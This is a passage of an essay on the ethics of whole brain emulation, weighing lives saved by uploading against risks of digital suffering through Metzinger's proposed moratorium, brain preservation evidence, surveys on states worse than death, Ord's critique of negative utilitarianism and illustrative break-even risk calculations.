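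*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a finished human emulation would be very helpful, since it would have roughly human values and might become clever enough to prevent a disaster with AI. The danger is that researchers would learn to copy useful parts of the brain's machinery long before they could copy all of it, and AI developers would use whatever worked. On this view, solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great, but solving between 5 and 95 percent of them would be quite bad. A project that makes real progress will most likely end up in that range.

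The post also argues against using machine learning to fill gaps in researchers' knowledge of how neurons behave. If engineers trained an emulation until it performed well, they might get something that acts like a person for 30 seconds and then drifts away from human thinking. The result would be a more capable AI but a worse copy of the person. The shortcut is also bad for welfare, because nobody could interpret the emulation's distress with confidence.

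The writer allows for exceptions. Mapping the brain's wiring without working out how it learns may do more good than harm. A project that kept everything secret until the emulation was complete would also avoid helping AI developers, but the writer thinks such secrecy is implausible.

Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Sandberg and Randal Koene are less worried. They doubt that emulation research would help AI very much, because people might copy a brain without understanding its algorithms. The answer probably depends on the kind of research. AI developers would learn almost nothing from better microscopes, but they might learn a lot from the rules by which synapses change with experience. An upload without those rules could never learn anything new, so uploading also needs the research most likely to speed up AI.

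In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk about joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argues that emulations may help people build safe AI. But she doesn't think a world with emulations would be stable, so uploads would at best give people more time and help to build it.

Someone whose main fear is AI might therefore prefer a pause on both technologies, if it holds. Their second choice would be finished uploads, because these begin with human values. Their last would be superintelligence produced by machine learning, which half-finished emulation research might hasten. Emulation could arrive before AGI only if governments coordinated a moratorium on machine-learned AGI, as Caviola and Saad's respondents also said. On the forecasts above, that moratorium would have to last about 15 years. A ban on uploads alone would rule out uploads without stopping machine-learned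 superintelligence.

Someone who mainly fears suffering might reverse the last two. If machine-learned systems feel nothing, a superintelligence that replaced humanity might cause less suffering than a badly run world of uploads, as long as it didn't simulate conscious people.

### Metzinger's moratorium

In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on all research that directly aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. *The problem of artificial suffering*, a critical summary of his paper, notes that his argument has deep implications for whole brain emulation. The ban would clearly cover uploading, because uploading would fail its purpose if the upload were not conscious.

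Metzinger begins with the principle that every being that can suffer matters morally. Evolution has already produced one explosion of suffering on Earth, in an immense number of animals. A second one, in machines, might be larger or more intense, and it might be irreversible. Scientists have no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that covers both hardware and animals, so nobody can calculate the risk. He thinks it is unethical to run incalculable risks of that size. He adds that the people who would cause the second explosion, from programmers to lawmakers, number a few million at most, and that many of them are already alive.

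Metzinger's argument for a ban relies heavily on the assumption that preventing suffering is more important than increasing happiness. If he is wrong, a ban is harder to justify, because the same ignorance that makes the risk incalculable also makes the benefits incalculable.

He wants governments to fund research into suffering during the ban, and the results could lead them to lift it early, extend it past 2050 or allow only certain kinds of experience. As a start, he names four conditions that any sufferer must meet, including consciousness and a model of oneself, which makes a pain feel like one's own. A designer could prevent suffering altogether by blocking any one of the four.

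This could be useful for AI, but it offers little to people who want to be uploaded. An upload with no sense of self might be safe from suffering, but it would hardly be the person who was scanned. Metzinger also concedes that the research he wants might produce the first artificial suffering. In a footnote, he credits Magnus Vinding, who writes on suffering-focused ethics, with the further worry that a precise theory of suffering would help malevolent people create it.

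*On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) starts from Metzinger's case for a ban and raises doubts that a machine could have something that regulates its behaviour, as pain does in animals, without suffering. If these doubts are justified, research might never find the safe design that would let governments lift the ban. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls Metzinger's argument unsound in its present form and accuses him of a category error in predicting human-like suffering in conscious artefacts. This objection is weaker for uploads than for AI in general, because their builders would be trying to make them as human-like as possible.

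Caviola and Saad asked their respondents about a shorter moratorium, on creating any digital minds before 2040, and told them to ignore whether anyone could enforce it. The median rating was 5 on a scale where 7 meant definitely good, and only 8 of 65 people thought the moratorium would be bad. Supporters wanted time to build institutions and to learn how to design happier minds. They also thought people would lose little by waiting, since they could still benefit from unconscious AI. That argument is reasonable for AI, but it doesn't apply to uploading, because an unconscious upload wouldn't save anyone's life.

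Opponents of a temporary ban feared that it would become permanent, or that computing power would accumulate during the pause and produce a sudden surge in the number of digital minds afterwards. The second worry resembles Eckersley and Sandberg's.

### Whether anyone could enforce a ban

Brain mapping serves medicine as well as uploading, since researchers want to know how the brain's wiring goes wrong in disease. A government that banned mapping would give up possible treatments for living patients to prevent harm to minds that may never exist. It would do better to allow mapping and ban a later step toward uploading.

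One option is to forbid anyone to map every synapse in a single human brain. This would hinder medical research much less than uploading, because medical researchers can learn a great deal from small samples of many people's brains and from animals. The rule would be easy to enforce at first, because a whole-brain map would now need tens of thousands of electron microscopes, which nobody could run secretly. Enforcement would become harder as mapping became cheaper, partly through medical research. Once someone had made a complete map, inspectors would have to search for a computer file instead of microscopes.

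Metzinger's wording creates a different problem, because his ban covers only people who *knowingly* risk creating consciousness. It would stop the teams most likely to treat an emulated mouse well, since they are the ones who fear it might feel pain. A team that accepted integrated information theory, and so believed that nothing on an ordinary computer can feel, could continue.

A ban on deliberately or knowingly creating digital minds would also miss those created by accident. Assuming again that machine learning came first, Caviola and Saad's respondents gave a median estimate that humans would intentionally create only 37 percent of the digital minds existing ten years after the first. The rest would mostly be by-products of systems built for something else. Uploading a person would be deliberate, so the ban would catch uploads more reliably than suffering AI. A law could avoid both problems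 by regulating what people build, such as any brain emulation above a certain number of neurons, whatever its builders believe about consciousness.

Even a well-drafted law might leave uploading to the least careful developers. Some respondents warned that countries outside a moratorium would push ahead, or that research would go underground and become less safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a ban there is a 60 percent chance that someone uploads a human by 2070, and a 20 percent chance that whoever does it first is careless. The chance of a careless first upload is then 12 percent. If a ban halves the chance of any upload to 30 percent but raises the chance that the first uploader is careless to 60 percent, the chance of a careless first upload rises to 18 percent. If the chance that the first uploader is careless rises only to 30 percent, the chance of a careless first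 upload falls to 9 percent. A ban reduces this danger only if it cuts the chance of any upload by a larger factor than it raises the chance that the first uploader is careless.

The small size of the field is a reason to expect a ban to work. A secret project would struggle to recruit from so few specialists. Emulation teams also rely heavily on one another's published work, as Eon did for its fly, and a rogue laboratory would have only what was published before the ban. This advantage may not last, because AI systems could eventually do the specialists' work.

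### Preserving brains in the meantime

The death toll of a delay looks terrible because everyone who dies during it seems lost for good. But if technicians could preserve a person's brain well enough, delaying uploading might not make that person's death permanent.

There are two main methods. Cryopreservation cools the brain after filling it with chemicals that act as antifreeze, since ice crystals would tear the tissue. Fixation uses aldehydes, which bind proteins together and stop them from decaying. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation combines the two:

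1. Technicians pump an aldehyde solution through the blood vessels, which fixes the cells in place.
2. Over several hours they pump in more and more antifreeze. The fixed tissue can't decay while this is going on.
3. They cool the brain to about −135 °C, where it turns into a glass-like solid with almost no ice.

McIntyre and Fahy introduced the method in 2015 with experiments on rabbits and pigs. After cooling and rewarming the brains, they examined them with electron microscopes and found crisp synapses and nerve fibres that were easy to trace. This is strong evidence that the method preserves structure, but nobody has read a memory out of a brain preserved this way. Fixation also leaves no cells alive, so the method suits people who would accept uploading. Those who hope to wake in their own bodies would need a future technology that could undo the fixation, or they might prefer ordinary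 cryopreservation.

Destructive uploading, as researchers now picture it, also begins by fixing a dead brain. If fixation loses something essential, the upload will fail whether the scan takes place that week or 50 years later. So for people who would have chosen this kind of uploading anyway, preservation adds only the risks of storage. If uploading could have reached half of those who died, a delay from 2050 to 2059 would lose 483 million people. If all of them were instead well preserved for ten years, and each stored brain had a 1 percent chance of being lost every year, about 46 million would be lost.

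Preservation is far below that scale, and nobody has revived a preserved person. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) cites reports of several hundred people preserved worldwide, with thousands more signed up.

Quality is also a problem, because cells start to break down when the heart stops, and clots can block the vessels that have to carry the chemicals. In the animal experiments, technicians avoided this by starting while the animals were under deep anaesthesia and their hearts were still beating. As far as Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues know, no country allows this for humans, even when a patient has chosen medically assisted death. In 2018 the American start-up Nectome proposed to do it for terminally ill customers, and took refundable $10,000 deposits for a waiting list. Until the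 law changes, most preserved human brains will probably be in worse condition than those of the rabbits and pigs.

### What doctors and neuroscientists expect

In October 2025 Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 334 US physicians through Sermo, an online community for doctors. They described an elderly patient with a healthy mind whom technicians had preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest. In this scenario, imaging and biopsies showed that the brain's synapses and key molecules were intact. The physicians gave a median estimate of 25.5 percent for the chance that the brain still held a significant amount of the information needed for long-term memory and personality, so that revival might be possible even in the distant future.

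A real patient's chances are much lower than 25.5 percent, because the question described a nearly perfect preservation. The procedure would also have to go well, the storage would have to last, and somebody would have to invent a way to revive the patient. If each of those has a 50 percent chance, 25.5 percent falls to about 3 percent. When the physicians were asked more plainly whether preservation could allow some form of revival, 28 percent found it plausible and 47 percent found it implausible.

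Neuroscientists have been more hopeful. *How likely is brain preservation to work* describes a survey in which 312 respondents read published findings on aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, then estimated the probability that a successfully preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median estimate was 41 percent, but respondents disagreed, and their answers seemed to fall into two clusters, one of them around 10 percent. Recovering a person would also require more than recovering some memories.

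All these numbers are educated guesses about something nobody has tried. Two of the three people who ran the physicians' survey work at organisations connected with preservation. Physicians who knew more about preservation gave higher estimates, perhaps because learning the details makes people more confident, or because enthusiasts are more likely to read up on it.

About 71 percent of the doctors surveyed would let a dying patient have heparin, a drug that prevents clots, purely to improve preservation. For a patient who had chosen an assisted death, 44 percent thought it should be legal to begin preservation before the heart stopped, and 29 percent disagreed. If lawmakers allowed both practices, preservation could improve long before anyone knew how to upload a person. A government that delays uploading to prevent suffering could fund this work in the meantime, and would then have a better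 answer to the people it was asking to wait.

Preservation brings back some of the danger that a delay is supposed to reduce, because preserved people can't choose who revives them. They may sign a contract with a careful charity and wake up 80 years later as the property of whoever bought its storage vats. A preserved brain is still safer than an upload, because a thief can't copy it over a network and would need an extremely expensive scan to get anything out of it. People could also leave instructions before they are preserved. For example, they could forbid anyone to scan them unless the law gives uploads the right to stop running, and require the custodian to destroy the brain if it can no longer protect it. But they would have to trust people who aren't born yet to follow those instructions.

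## Whether lives saved can outweigh extreme suffering

People who tell a custodian to destroy their preserved brain if a thief might get it have decided that some lives are worse than death. The supporter of uploading on LessWrong disagreed, arguing that nobody can reverse death. Researchers have asked seriously ill people a milder version of the question of whether some lives are worse than death.

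### What seriously ill patients say

Between July 2015 and March 2016, Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern interviewed 180 patients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. According to The Penn Gazette, the patients were 60 or older and had cancer, serious heart failure or severe lung disease. None had any limit on life-sustaining treatment in their medical records. Rubin describes the method in *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a post for CHIBE, a behavioural economics centre at the university. The interviewers named one condition at a time, and patients rated it as worse than death, neither better nor worse, or a little, somewhat or much better.

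Slightly more than half of the patients rated bowel and bladder incontinence as worse than death, and a similar majority said the same of depending on a breathing machine. Most rated being unable to get out of bed, being confused all the time, relying on a feeding tube and needing constant care as equal to or worse than death. Sotala and Gloor therefore slightly overstate the result when they write that a majority rated relying on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death.

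A later study of 29 older adults with serious illnesses, which SAGE Palliative Medicine (2022) discussed in a podcast, helps to explain such ratings. The participants most often called a state as bad as death because they would burden the people they loved and could no longer maintain human connections. An upload in solitary confinement would have no human connections. But nobody asked either group about torture.

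### Health scores below zero

Health economists turn such judgements into numbers. The EQ-5D-5L, a widely used questionnaire, rates a person's mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety on five levels each, which makes 3,125 possible health states. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) estimates values for all of them from interviews with 1,200 British adults about 102 of the states.

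The interviews used the time trade-off method. Someone who thinks ten years in a state are as good as seven years in full health gives that state a value of 0.7. If they would rather be dead than live in the state, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones and asks how many healthy years alone would be as good as all twenty. If the answer is four, the ten bad years have cancelled out six healthy ones, so the state has a value of −0.6.

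In the new set of values, the worst state on the questionnaire scores −0.567, so a year in it cancels a little over half a year of good health. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, compare this with −0.594 in an older British set and −0.285 in one for England alone. NICE, which decides which treatments are worth their cost to England's health service, has used the new values to appraise treatments for adults since August 2026, so negative values are already part of ordinary health policy.

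The scale can't go below −1, because nobody can give up more than the ten healthy years on offer. Someone who thought one year of torment would cancel a hundred good years would get the same score as someone who thought it would cancel one. These values show that many people consider some states worse than death, but they give almost no evidence of how much worse than death torture is.

The answers also depend on what people are told about the patient. *Does context matter?* describes an experiment in which researchers told some people that the patient needed palliative care, had three months to live and had limited support. The share of health states valued as worse than death rose from 12.2 percent without this description to 24.6 percent with it in the United Kingdom, from 15.5 to 32.5 percent in Australia, and from 5.3 to 14.7 percent in Ireland.

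### What these answers don't show

Rubin warns against taking her patients' ratings literally. Most of them weren't living in the conditions they rated, and people are poor at predicting how they will feel. Someone who hears the word "incontinence" may also think only of that and forget that the rest of life would go on. People who end up in a condition they dreaded may adapt to it.

*Quality of life in the over-80-year-old medical patient following intensive care*, a small British follow-up of survivors, reports a similar result. Patients felt that their lives had got worse since their admission, yet 21 of 25 would want intensive care again if they needed it. However, the study covered only survivors, and just 27 of the 49 people who received the questionnaire returned it, so those who regretted the treatment most may have died or not replied.

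Sotala and Gloor discuss a study of slum-dwellers in Calcutta who reported more satisfaction with their lives than an outsider might expect. One mother who had lost two daughters still took joy in her son, her marriage and her daily prayers. But satisfaction is a judgement about one's life as a whole, and a satisfied person can still feel a great deal of pain. Sotala and Gloor leave open how much can be learned about suffering from the study.

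People who call a condition "worse than death" may not mean that they would rather be dead. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients* cautions doctors against reading the phrase that way when they decide whether to treat people who have lost their mental capacities and never stated their wishes.

People adapt to using a wheelchair, which is a good reason to doubt healthy people's judgments of how bad it would be. Adaptation is a much weaker reason to doubt their judgments of torture, because a torturer can change methods whenever the victim gets used to one, and an upload's captor could restore a version from before it adapted. People who adapt also usually have something left to enjoy, as the mother in Calcutta did.

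Better surveys would still leave a larger gap. A patient who would rather die than live on a ventilator is comparing two futures of their own, but uploading might save one person and lead to the torment of another. What patients would accept for themselves doesn't settle what they may impose on somebody else, so answering that question takes a moral theory.

### What moral theories say

The table gives the rough position of five kinds of theory. The versions that people actually hold vary a good deal.

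| View | Saving people who would otherwise die | Creating happy uploads | Creating uploads in torment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | good | equally good for each happy year | bad, but enough happiness outweighs it |
| Prioritarianism | good, but less so if they have already lived long and well | good | especially bad, but enough benefit outweighs it |
| Rights-based views | people may claim the chance to be saved | nobody has a right to be created | wrong, whatever others gain |
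| Favouring existing people | very good | neutral | bad |
| Lexical view | good, if it doesn't add extreme suffering | good, on the same condition | no amount of happiness outweighs it |

**Classical utilitarians** add up happiness and subtract suffering. Sotala and Gloor write that, on this view, 10<sup>20</sup> happy lives may be as good as 10<sup>20</sup> miserable lives are bad. A classical utilitarian could accept an astronomical number of suffering uploads in exchange for a still larger number of happy ones. The only kind of suffering outcome a classical utilitarian would avoid in all circumstances is the pan-generational one, in which misery outweighs happiness over the whole of history.

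**Prioritarianism** holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Uploads in torment would be among the worst-off beings possible, so relieving them would take strong priority over giving a thousand extra years to an 85-year-old who has had a good life. By the same reasoning, a dying child has a far stronger claim than the 85-year-old. But the extra weight given to the worst off is finite, so a prioritarian would still accept some torment if enough people gained enough from it.

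A **rights-based** theory is about what people may do to one another, so total benefits and harms matter less. Sotala and Gloor suggest that enormous, inescapable suffering would violate a mind's right to meaningful autonomy. The captor would commit that violation, and supplying a tool doesn't by itself make someone responsible for its misuse. Engineers who built a scanner for consenting patients might therefore wrong nobody, but a company that sold copies to buyers it hadn't checked would share the blame. The dying also have rights, so a government that forbids a willing adult to have a scan needs a better reason than the possibility that someone might someday misuse scans.

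**Favouring existing people**, as Bostrom's person-affecting view does, changes the argument most. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, which Sotala and Gloor adapt, was that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On this view, helping a million people in pain takes priority over creating ten million happy ones.

This view strengthens the case for saving lives, because most of the people uploading could save in the 2050s are already alive. Someone who turns 80 in 2055, for example, was born in 1975. It weakens the case for creating vast numbers of happy uploads. The trillions of future lives in Bostrom's estimate would no longer count in favour of developing uploading, but tormented copies would still count against it, since anyone who comes into existence and suffers is badly off. Someone with this view could reasonably support scanning dying people but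 forbid copying the resulting uploads.

The view is hard to state without contradiction. It implies that creating an upload with a good life is neutral, and that creating the same upload with a much better life is also neutral. If neutral means "exactly as good as creating nobody", the two lives must be equally good, which is false. Sotala and Gloor cite the philosopher Hilary Greaves on how hard it is to find an acceptable theory that captures the idea of neutrality. The philosophers David Benatar and Christoph Fehige avoid the problem by holding that a new life is neutral at best, and only if it contains no suffering or frustrated desire, but their position implies that almost every birth is a mistake.

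A **lexical view** holds that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Sotala and Gloor trace this intuition to the common belief that no number of minor pains could add up to something worse than torture, and to Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a joyful city that depends on the misery of one child. David Pearce, who proposes replacing suffering with "gradients of bliss", writes that no amount of fun could justify Auschwitz.

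A related Epicurean and Buddhist idea is that happiness is just the absence of suffering. If so, a thousand extra untroubled years have no value in themselves, and the strongest remaining reason to save a person's life is that the person doesn't want to lose it.

### Ord's objections

The best-known attack on negative utilitarianism is Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. Negative utilitarians judge actions by their results, as other utilitarians do, but give suffering more weight than happiness. Ord divides them by how much more. Absolute negative utilitarians count only suffering. Lexical negative utilitarians also count happiness, but think no amount of it can outweigh even the slightest suffering. Those who hold a lexical threshold view think happiness can outweigh mild suffering but not the worst. Weak negative utilitarians think enough happiness can outweigh any suffering,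 but that it takes more happiness than suffering to do so.

Ord tests absolute and lexical negative utilitarianism on a utopia without suffering. Suppose its people are about to lose almost all their joy and spend their lives listening to muzak and eating potatoes. An absolute negative utilitarian who could prevent this would have no reason to, because nobody would suffer. A lexical negative utilitarian would want to prevent the loss, but would also cause it to spare one person the prick of a rose thorn. Ord calls both theories "devastatingly callous".

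The threshold view escapes these examples, and it is also the version that matters most for uploading, so Ord's argument against it deserves more attention. It runs like this:

1. Arrange pains in a long row from extreme agony to a pinprick, each barely different from the next.
2. Unless some step in the row makes an infinite difference, a million people in agony are only finitely many times as bad as a million people with a pinprick.
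3. Unless one extra pinprick can make an infinite difference, a million pinpricks are only finitely many times as bad as one.
4. A happy year of life outweighs one pinprick.
5. If happiness can keep adding up without limit, some number of happy years therefore outweighs a million people in agony.

A defender of the threshold has to reject one of these steps. They might say that at some point a barely noticeable increase makes the pain infinitely worse, or that happiness stops adding up. Ord finds every option unattractive but admits that somebody might accept one if they had to.

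He argues that the weak view is unclear about what "suffering counts double" means, since neither suffering nor happiness has a natural unit. The obvious common unit is how much each contributes to a person's well-being. But then the weak view rules out trades that people want to make. If everyone would gladly accept 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness, a view that counts suffering more than double implies that we should stop them, which would leave everyone worse off.

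Ord also objects to what negative utilitarianism implies about death. Many negative utilitarians think the average human life contains more bad than good. If so, most murders benefit the victim, and the best hospital would save nobody. The philosopher R. N. Smart made the most famous version of this objection decades earlier, pointing out that someone who cares only about reducing suffering should want to destroy the world. A strict negative utilitarian can't count the lives saved by uploading, or by medicines such as penicillin, as a benefit.

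### Replies to Ord

Knutsson complains that Ord makes strong claims with too few caveats and doesn't direct readers to the published work that disputes them. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* adds that the essay misleads readers about Karl Popper, whose remarks on suffering inspired negative utilitarianism. These complaints are about fairness, and Ord's arguments could be sound even if the complaints are justified.

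A better reply is that classical utilitarians have the same problems. The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who criticizes negative utilitarianism, concedes this for many of the common objections. For example, if computers could support far more happiness per unit of energy than bodies, a classical utilitarian would have to approve of painlessly killing everyone and running happier uploads in their place.

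Classical utilitarianism also implies what philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A world of 10 billion blissful people, each at +100, has a total welfare of 10<sup>12</sup>. A second world has a trillion people in torment at −100 each, and 10<sup>17</sup> people whose lives are barely worth living at +0.01 each. Its total is higher, at 9 × 10<sup>14</sup>, so a classical utilitarian must prefer it. This second world looks uncomfortably like an economy of copied workers on subsistence wages.

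In a short video, Benthamite answers the complaint about units by defining one unit of happiness as the happiest brain that a fixed number of particles could make. One unit of suffering is the most miserable brain that the same particles could make. "Suffering counts double" then has a clear meaning, though nobody could measure either unit today, and the definitions give no reason to choose double over any other number.

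Ord's argument about trades that make everyone better off has less force when one person suffers and another benefits. Popper objected "especially" to outweighing one man's pain with another man's pleasure. A person can consistently allow a dying patient to accept a painful year of adjustment in return for a good century, but refuse to secure that century through a stranger's captivity. This distinction can be used to defend the intuition that makes many people reluctant to build uploads, but not negative utilitarianism, which ignores who bears the pain.

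Ord's objections to the absolute and strict lexical views seem decisive. The threshold view is harder to dismiss, because Ord himself distrusts intuitions about millions and billions of people, and every view in this dispute has strange implications for numbers that large.

### A break-even calculation

Most of these theories can be compared in one formula. The numbers that follow are illustrative and measure nothing.

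Suppose that building uploads ten years sooner saves 600 million people, about half of those expected to die in the 2090s, and that each gains 1,000 good years. The benefit is 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> life-years. Suppose also that building sooner raises the probability of a terrible outcome by *p*. Let *S* be the years of extreme suffering in that outcome, and let *k* be the number of good years needed to balance one of them. The expected loss is *p* × *k* × *S*, so the two sides are equal when

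*p* = 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> / (*k* × *S*)

Building sooner is worthwhile only if the added probability is below this figure.

| Years of extreme suffering (*S*) | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 60% | 6% | 0.06% |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 6 in 100,000 | 6 in a million | 6 in 100 million |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 6 in a billion | 6 in 10 billion | 6 in a trillion |

The top row could describe a billion captives held for a thousand years each, and the bottom row a trillion captives held for 100 million years each. If *k* is 10, a supporter of building sooner can accept up to 6 percentage points of added risk in the first case and practically none in the second.

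Delaying uploading prevents torment only if it lowers the risk, so only the risk added by starting earlier counts. If the terrible outcome has a 10 percent chance when uploading starts in 2090 and a 7 percent chance when it starts in 2100, the added risk is 3 percentage points, and at *S* = 10<sup>12</sup> and *k* = 10 the earlier date is better.

Doubt about whether an upload would be conscious does not change the break-even figure, but doubt about whether it would be the original person lowers it. If a conscious upload has only a 50 percent chance of being the original person, the figure falls from 6 percent to 3 percent. It also falls if people value their later centuries less. Counting only the first 100 extra years lowers it to 0.6 percent.

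Moral theories differ on how to set *k*. A classical utilitarian sets it by the intensity of the pain alone. A weak negative utilitarian who counts suffering double doubles *k*, and a prioritarian raises it because the victims are so badly off. Based on the British health values, *k* would be 0.567 for the worst state on the questionnaire, but a person in that state can still be receiving kind care. Sotala and Gloor cite a review of psychological research which found that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones. That supports a *k* above 1 for human minds but doesn't help in choosing between 10 and 1,000.

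On a lexical view, *k* is infinite and the break-even probability is zero. Building could still be justified, because ordinary deaths involve extreme suffering too. If 1 percent of the 600 million would otherwise die after a month of agony, and an earlier scan would spare them that month, building would prevent 500,000 years of extreme suffering. If *S* is 10<sup>12</sup>, someone with a lexical view should then accept an added risk of up to one in 2 million. So even someone who thinks nothing outweighs extreme suffering has to compare how much of it each choice would lead to.

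A rights-based theory doesn't fit the formula, since it cares who does what to whom.

### Adding a vast happy future

The calculation so far puts a possible catastrophe of cosmic size on one side and only today's patients on the other. A supporter can fairly object that uploads might also have a wonderful future. Let *G* be the number of good years in that future, and let *q* be how much building sooner raises its probability. Building sooner is then worthwhile if

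6 × 10<sup>11</sup> + *q* × *G* > *p* × *k* × *S*

Suppose *G* and *S* are both 10<sup>20</sup>, *k* is 10 and *q* is one percentage point. The happy future adds 10<sup>18</sup> expected years, more than a million times what the saved patients contribute, and the break-even risk rises from 6 in 10 billion to about one in a thousand. The 600 million people now hardly affect the answer, which depends almost entirely on whether *q*/*p* is greater than *k* × *S*/*G*. Here, the probability of the good future has to rise by more than ten times as much as that of the bad one. If the bad future contained only a hundredth as many years as the good one, it would have to rise by only a tenth as much.

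Nobody knows how likely a good outcome is relative to a bad one. Sotala and Gloor grant the optimist's main point, that people want the future to go well and hardly anyone wants it to go badly for its own sake. But they respond with what they call the Anna Karenina principle, which holds that many things have to go right together for a good result, while one failure can be enough for a bad one. This is a reason to doubt that good outcomes are vastly more likely than bad ones, but it doesn't establish the ratio. Many failures would also leave the universe empty rather than full of suffering.

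The size of *q* is also open to dispute, because building ten years sooner may change only *when* the happy future begins. If its resources would last a billion years, as in the earlier example about Bostrom's argument, ten years is one part in 100 million of that time, and the gain from building sooner falls from 10<sup>20</sup> good years to 10<sup>12</sup>. That is roughly as much as the patients gain, and the break-even risk returns to 16 in 10 billion. The vast future dominates the calculation only if building sooner makes that future more likely to happen at all, for instance because a delay would lead to a permanent ban.

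People who favour existing lives would drop *G* and keep *S*, so the highest risk they could tolerate is 6 in 10 billion. Although they have the strongest reason to save today's patients, in this calculation they can tolerate far less risk than a classical utilitarian who expects a great future.

### Expected value, maximin and maxipok

The formulas so far use expected value, so we multiply each outcome's value by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. Bostrom has proposed a different rule of thumb, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A third rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

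Invented probabilities show how the three can disagree. The modest future in the table is one in which humanity flourishes without uploads.

| Option | Great future (+100) | Modest future (+40) | Extinction (0) | Mass torment (−1,000) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build soon | 85% | 0% | 14.9% | 0.1% | 84 |
| Build after a delay | 60% | 30% | 9.95% | 0.05% | 71.5 |
| Ban | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 32 |

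Building soon has the highest expected value. The delay is best under maxipok, because it has a 90 percent chance of an OK outcome, compared with 85 percent for building soon and 80 percent for a ban. The ban is best under maximin, because its worst possible outcome, extinction, is less bad than the worst outcomes of the other two options.

If mass torment were a hundred times as bad, at −100,000, the expected values would be −15 for building soon, 22 for the delay and 32 for the ban. The ban would then be best by expected value as well as by maximin. The delay would still be best under maxipok, which counts extinction and torment equally as catastrophes, however bad each is. Maxipok also counts a mostly happy civilisation as OK even if a small fraction of its uploads live in agony, as long as humanity keeps its potential. Which option is best under maxipok also depends on what counts as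 a catastrophe. Someone who thinks that a world without uploads permanently wastes most of humanity's potential would count the modest future as a catastrophe, and building soon would then be best.

Bostrom rejects maximin because he takes extinction to be the worst case. Any action might be followed by extinction, so under maximin we should do whatever is best if extinction is coming anyway, such as enjoying the time we have left. Sotala and Gloor reply that some outcomes are worse than extinction, so under maximin we should avoid the worst suffering, which in practice might require much the same actions as maxipok. They add that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe is broad enough to include these outcomes, even though people who use the term mostly talk about extinction.

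They are right about the partying, but their argument doesn't make maximin a good rule for uploading, and they accept that there may be other reasons to reject it. The ban comes out best in the table only because its chance of mass torment is exactly zero. If a superintelligence might create suffering minds without scanning anybody, the ban also carries a small chance of mass torment. All three options then have the same worst case, and maximin gives no reason to prefer one. Following maximin would also mean giving up 600 million lives to remove a one-in-a-trillion danger.

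### Tiny chances of vast harm

Expected value has a similar weakness once the numbers are large enough. At *S* = 10<sup>20</sup> and *k* = 10, an added risk of one in a billion is enough to outweigh 600 million lives. Nobody can distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-trillion risk for a technology that doesn't exist. If someone imagines a catastrophe of 10<sup>30</sup> years, the break-even risk drops to 6 in 10<sup>20</sup>. A supporter of uploading could then reverse the result by imagining a large enough paradise.

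Philosophers call it fanaticism to let a minute chance of something enormous override any certain good. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2020), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show why it is hard to avoid. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you a 99.9 percent chance of ten years, which seems well worth the risk. He then offers a hundred years at a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each trade looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them you have less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of an unimaginably long life, and you will almost certainly die today.

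The same reasoning applies to harm. It seems better to prevent a 99.9 percent chance of ten years of torture than to prevent one year that is sure to happen. After enough such steps, you would allow a year of torture that is sure to happen in order to prevent much longer torture that will almost certainly never happen.

Beckstead and Thomas find three ways to respond, all unpleasant. You can accept the final gamble. You can refuse some trade along the way, which means passing up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or you can deny that a chain of improvements leaves you better off at the end than at the start.

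A regulator who treats any probability below some threshold as zero would have to apply the threshold to the combined risk from the whole industry, and perhaps from the whole future, which may not be tiny. If the threshold were one in a billion and applied to each upload company separately, a company that added a risk of 6 in 10 billion could ignore it. A thousand such companies could each do the same, even though together they would add a risk of about 6 in 10 million.

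For uploading, the problem may be less pressing than it seems from the largest numbers. The top row of the break-even table involves a billion captives and a risk of a few percent, and governments routinely plan for less likely disasters. The history of slavery and factory farming makes it hard to call such a risk negligible. A case for caution based on a billion victims doesn't depend on 10<sup>20</sup> years of suffering, and it is easier to check because there is some evidence about how thieves, owners and inspectors behave. The cosmic scenarios are still a reason to adopt safeguards that sacrifice few lives, but they are a poor basis for letting hundreds of millions of people die.

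Lexical views are the most vulnerable to fanaticism. If no number of happy lives can outweigh one case of torture, we shouldn't save everybody if doing so even slightly raises the chance of one more case, unless it prevents as much torture elsewhere. Most people who hold such views presumably want to ignore chances that small. But Ord's argument against the threshold has the same structure as the devil's trades, a long series of small steps that each seem harmless. Anyone who refuses to follow the devil's trades to the end already accepts that such a series can lead them astray, so they have reason to be somewhat less sure of Ord's argument.
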